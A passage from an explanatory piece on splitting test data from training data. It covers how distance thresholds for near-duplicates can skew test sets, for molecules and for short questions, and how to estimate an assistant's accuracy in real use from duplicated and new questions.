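A test strictly separated from the training data can differ from real use. Employees ask the same questions about leave and expenses every week, and an assistant should learn to handle them. A test that excludes every familiar question would underestimate how well the assistant works for its users.

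Strict separation can also change the kinds of examples in a test. *Critical Mass* (2026) examined this by linking molecules that differed by no more than a fixed amount. At the stricter threshold, the rule in effect filtered molecules by size, and no 80/10/10 split was possible. A lower threshold allowed an almost unbiased split, but some test molecules could then differ from training molecules by a single ring.

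Text can have the same problem. A rule that links questions differing by up to five words would link every pair of five-word questions, because replacing every word takes only five changes. The short questions would form one large component, and if it went into training, the test would contain only longer questions. A threshold based on the proportion of words that differ would avoid this.

Developers can keep the strict test to measure performance on new cases and add a sample of recent user questions to estimate performance in use, recording which ones have near matches in training. The model in the earlier example scored 95% on duplicated questions and 60% on new ones, so it would average 84.5% in use if 70% of users' questions had near matches. That estimate holds only while those questions keep their old labels and answers, so developers will need to recalculate it when the handbook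 changes in January.
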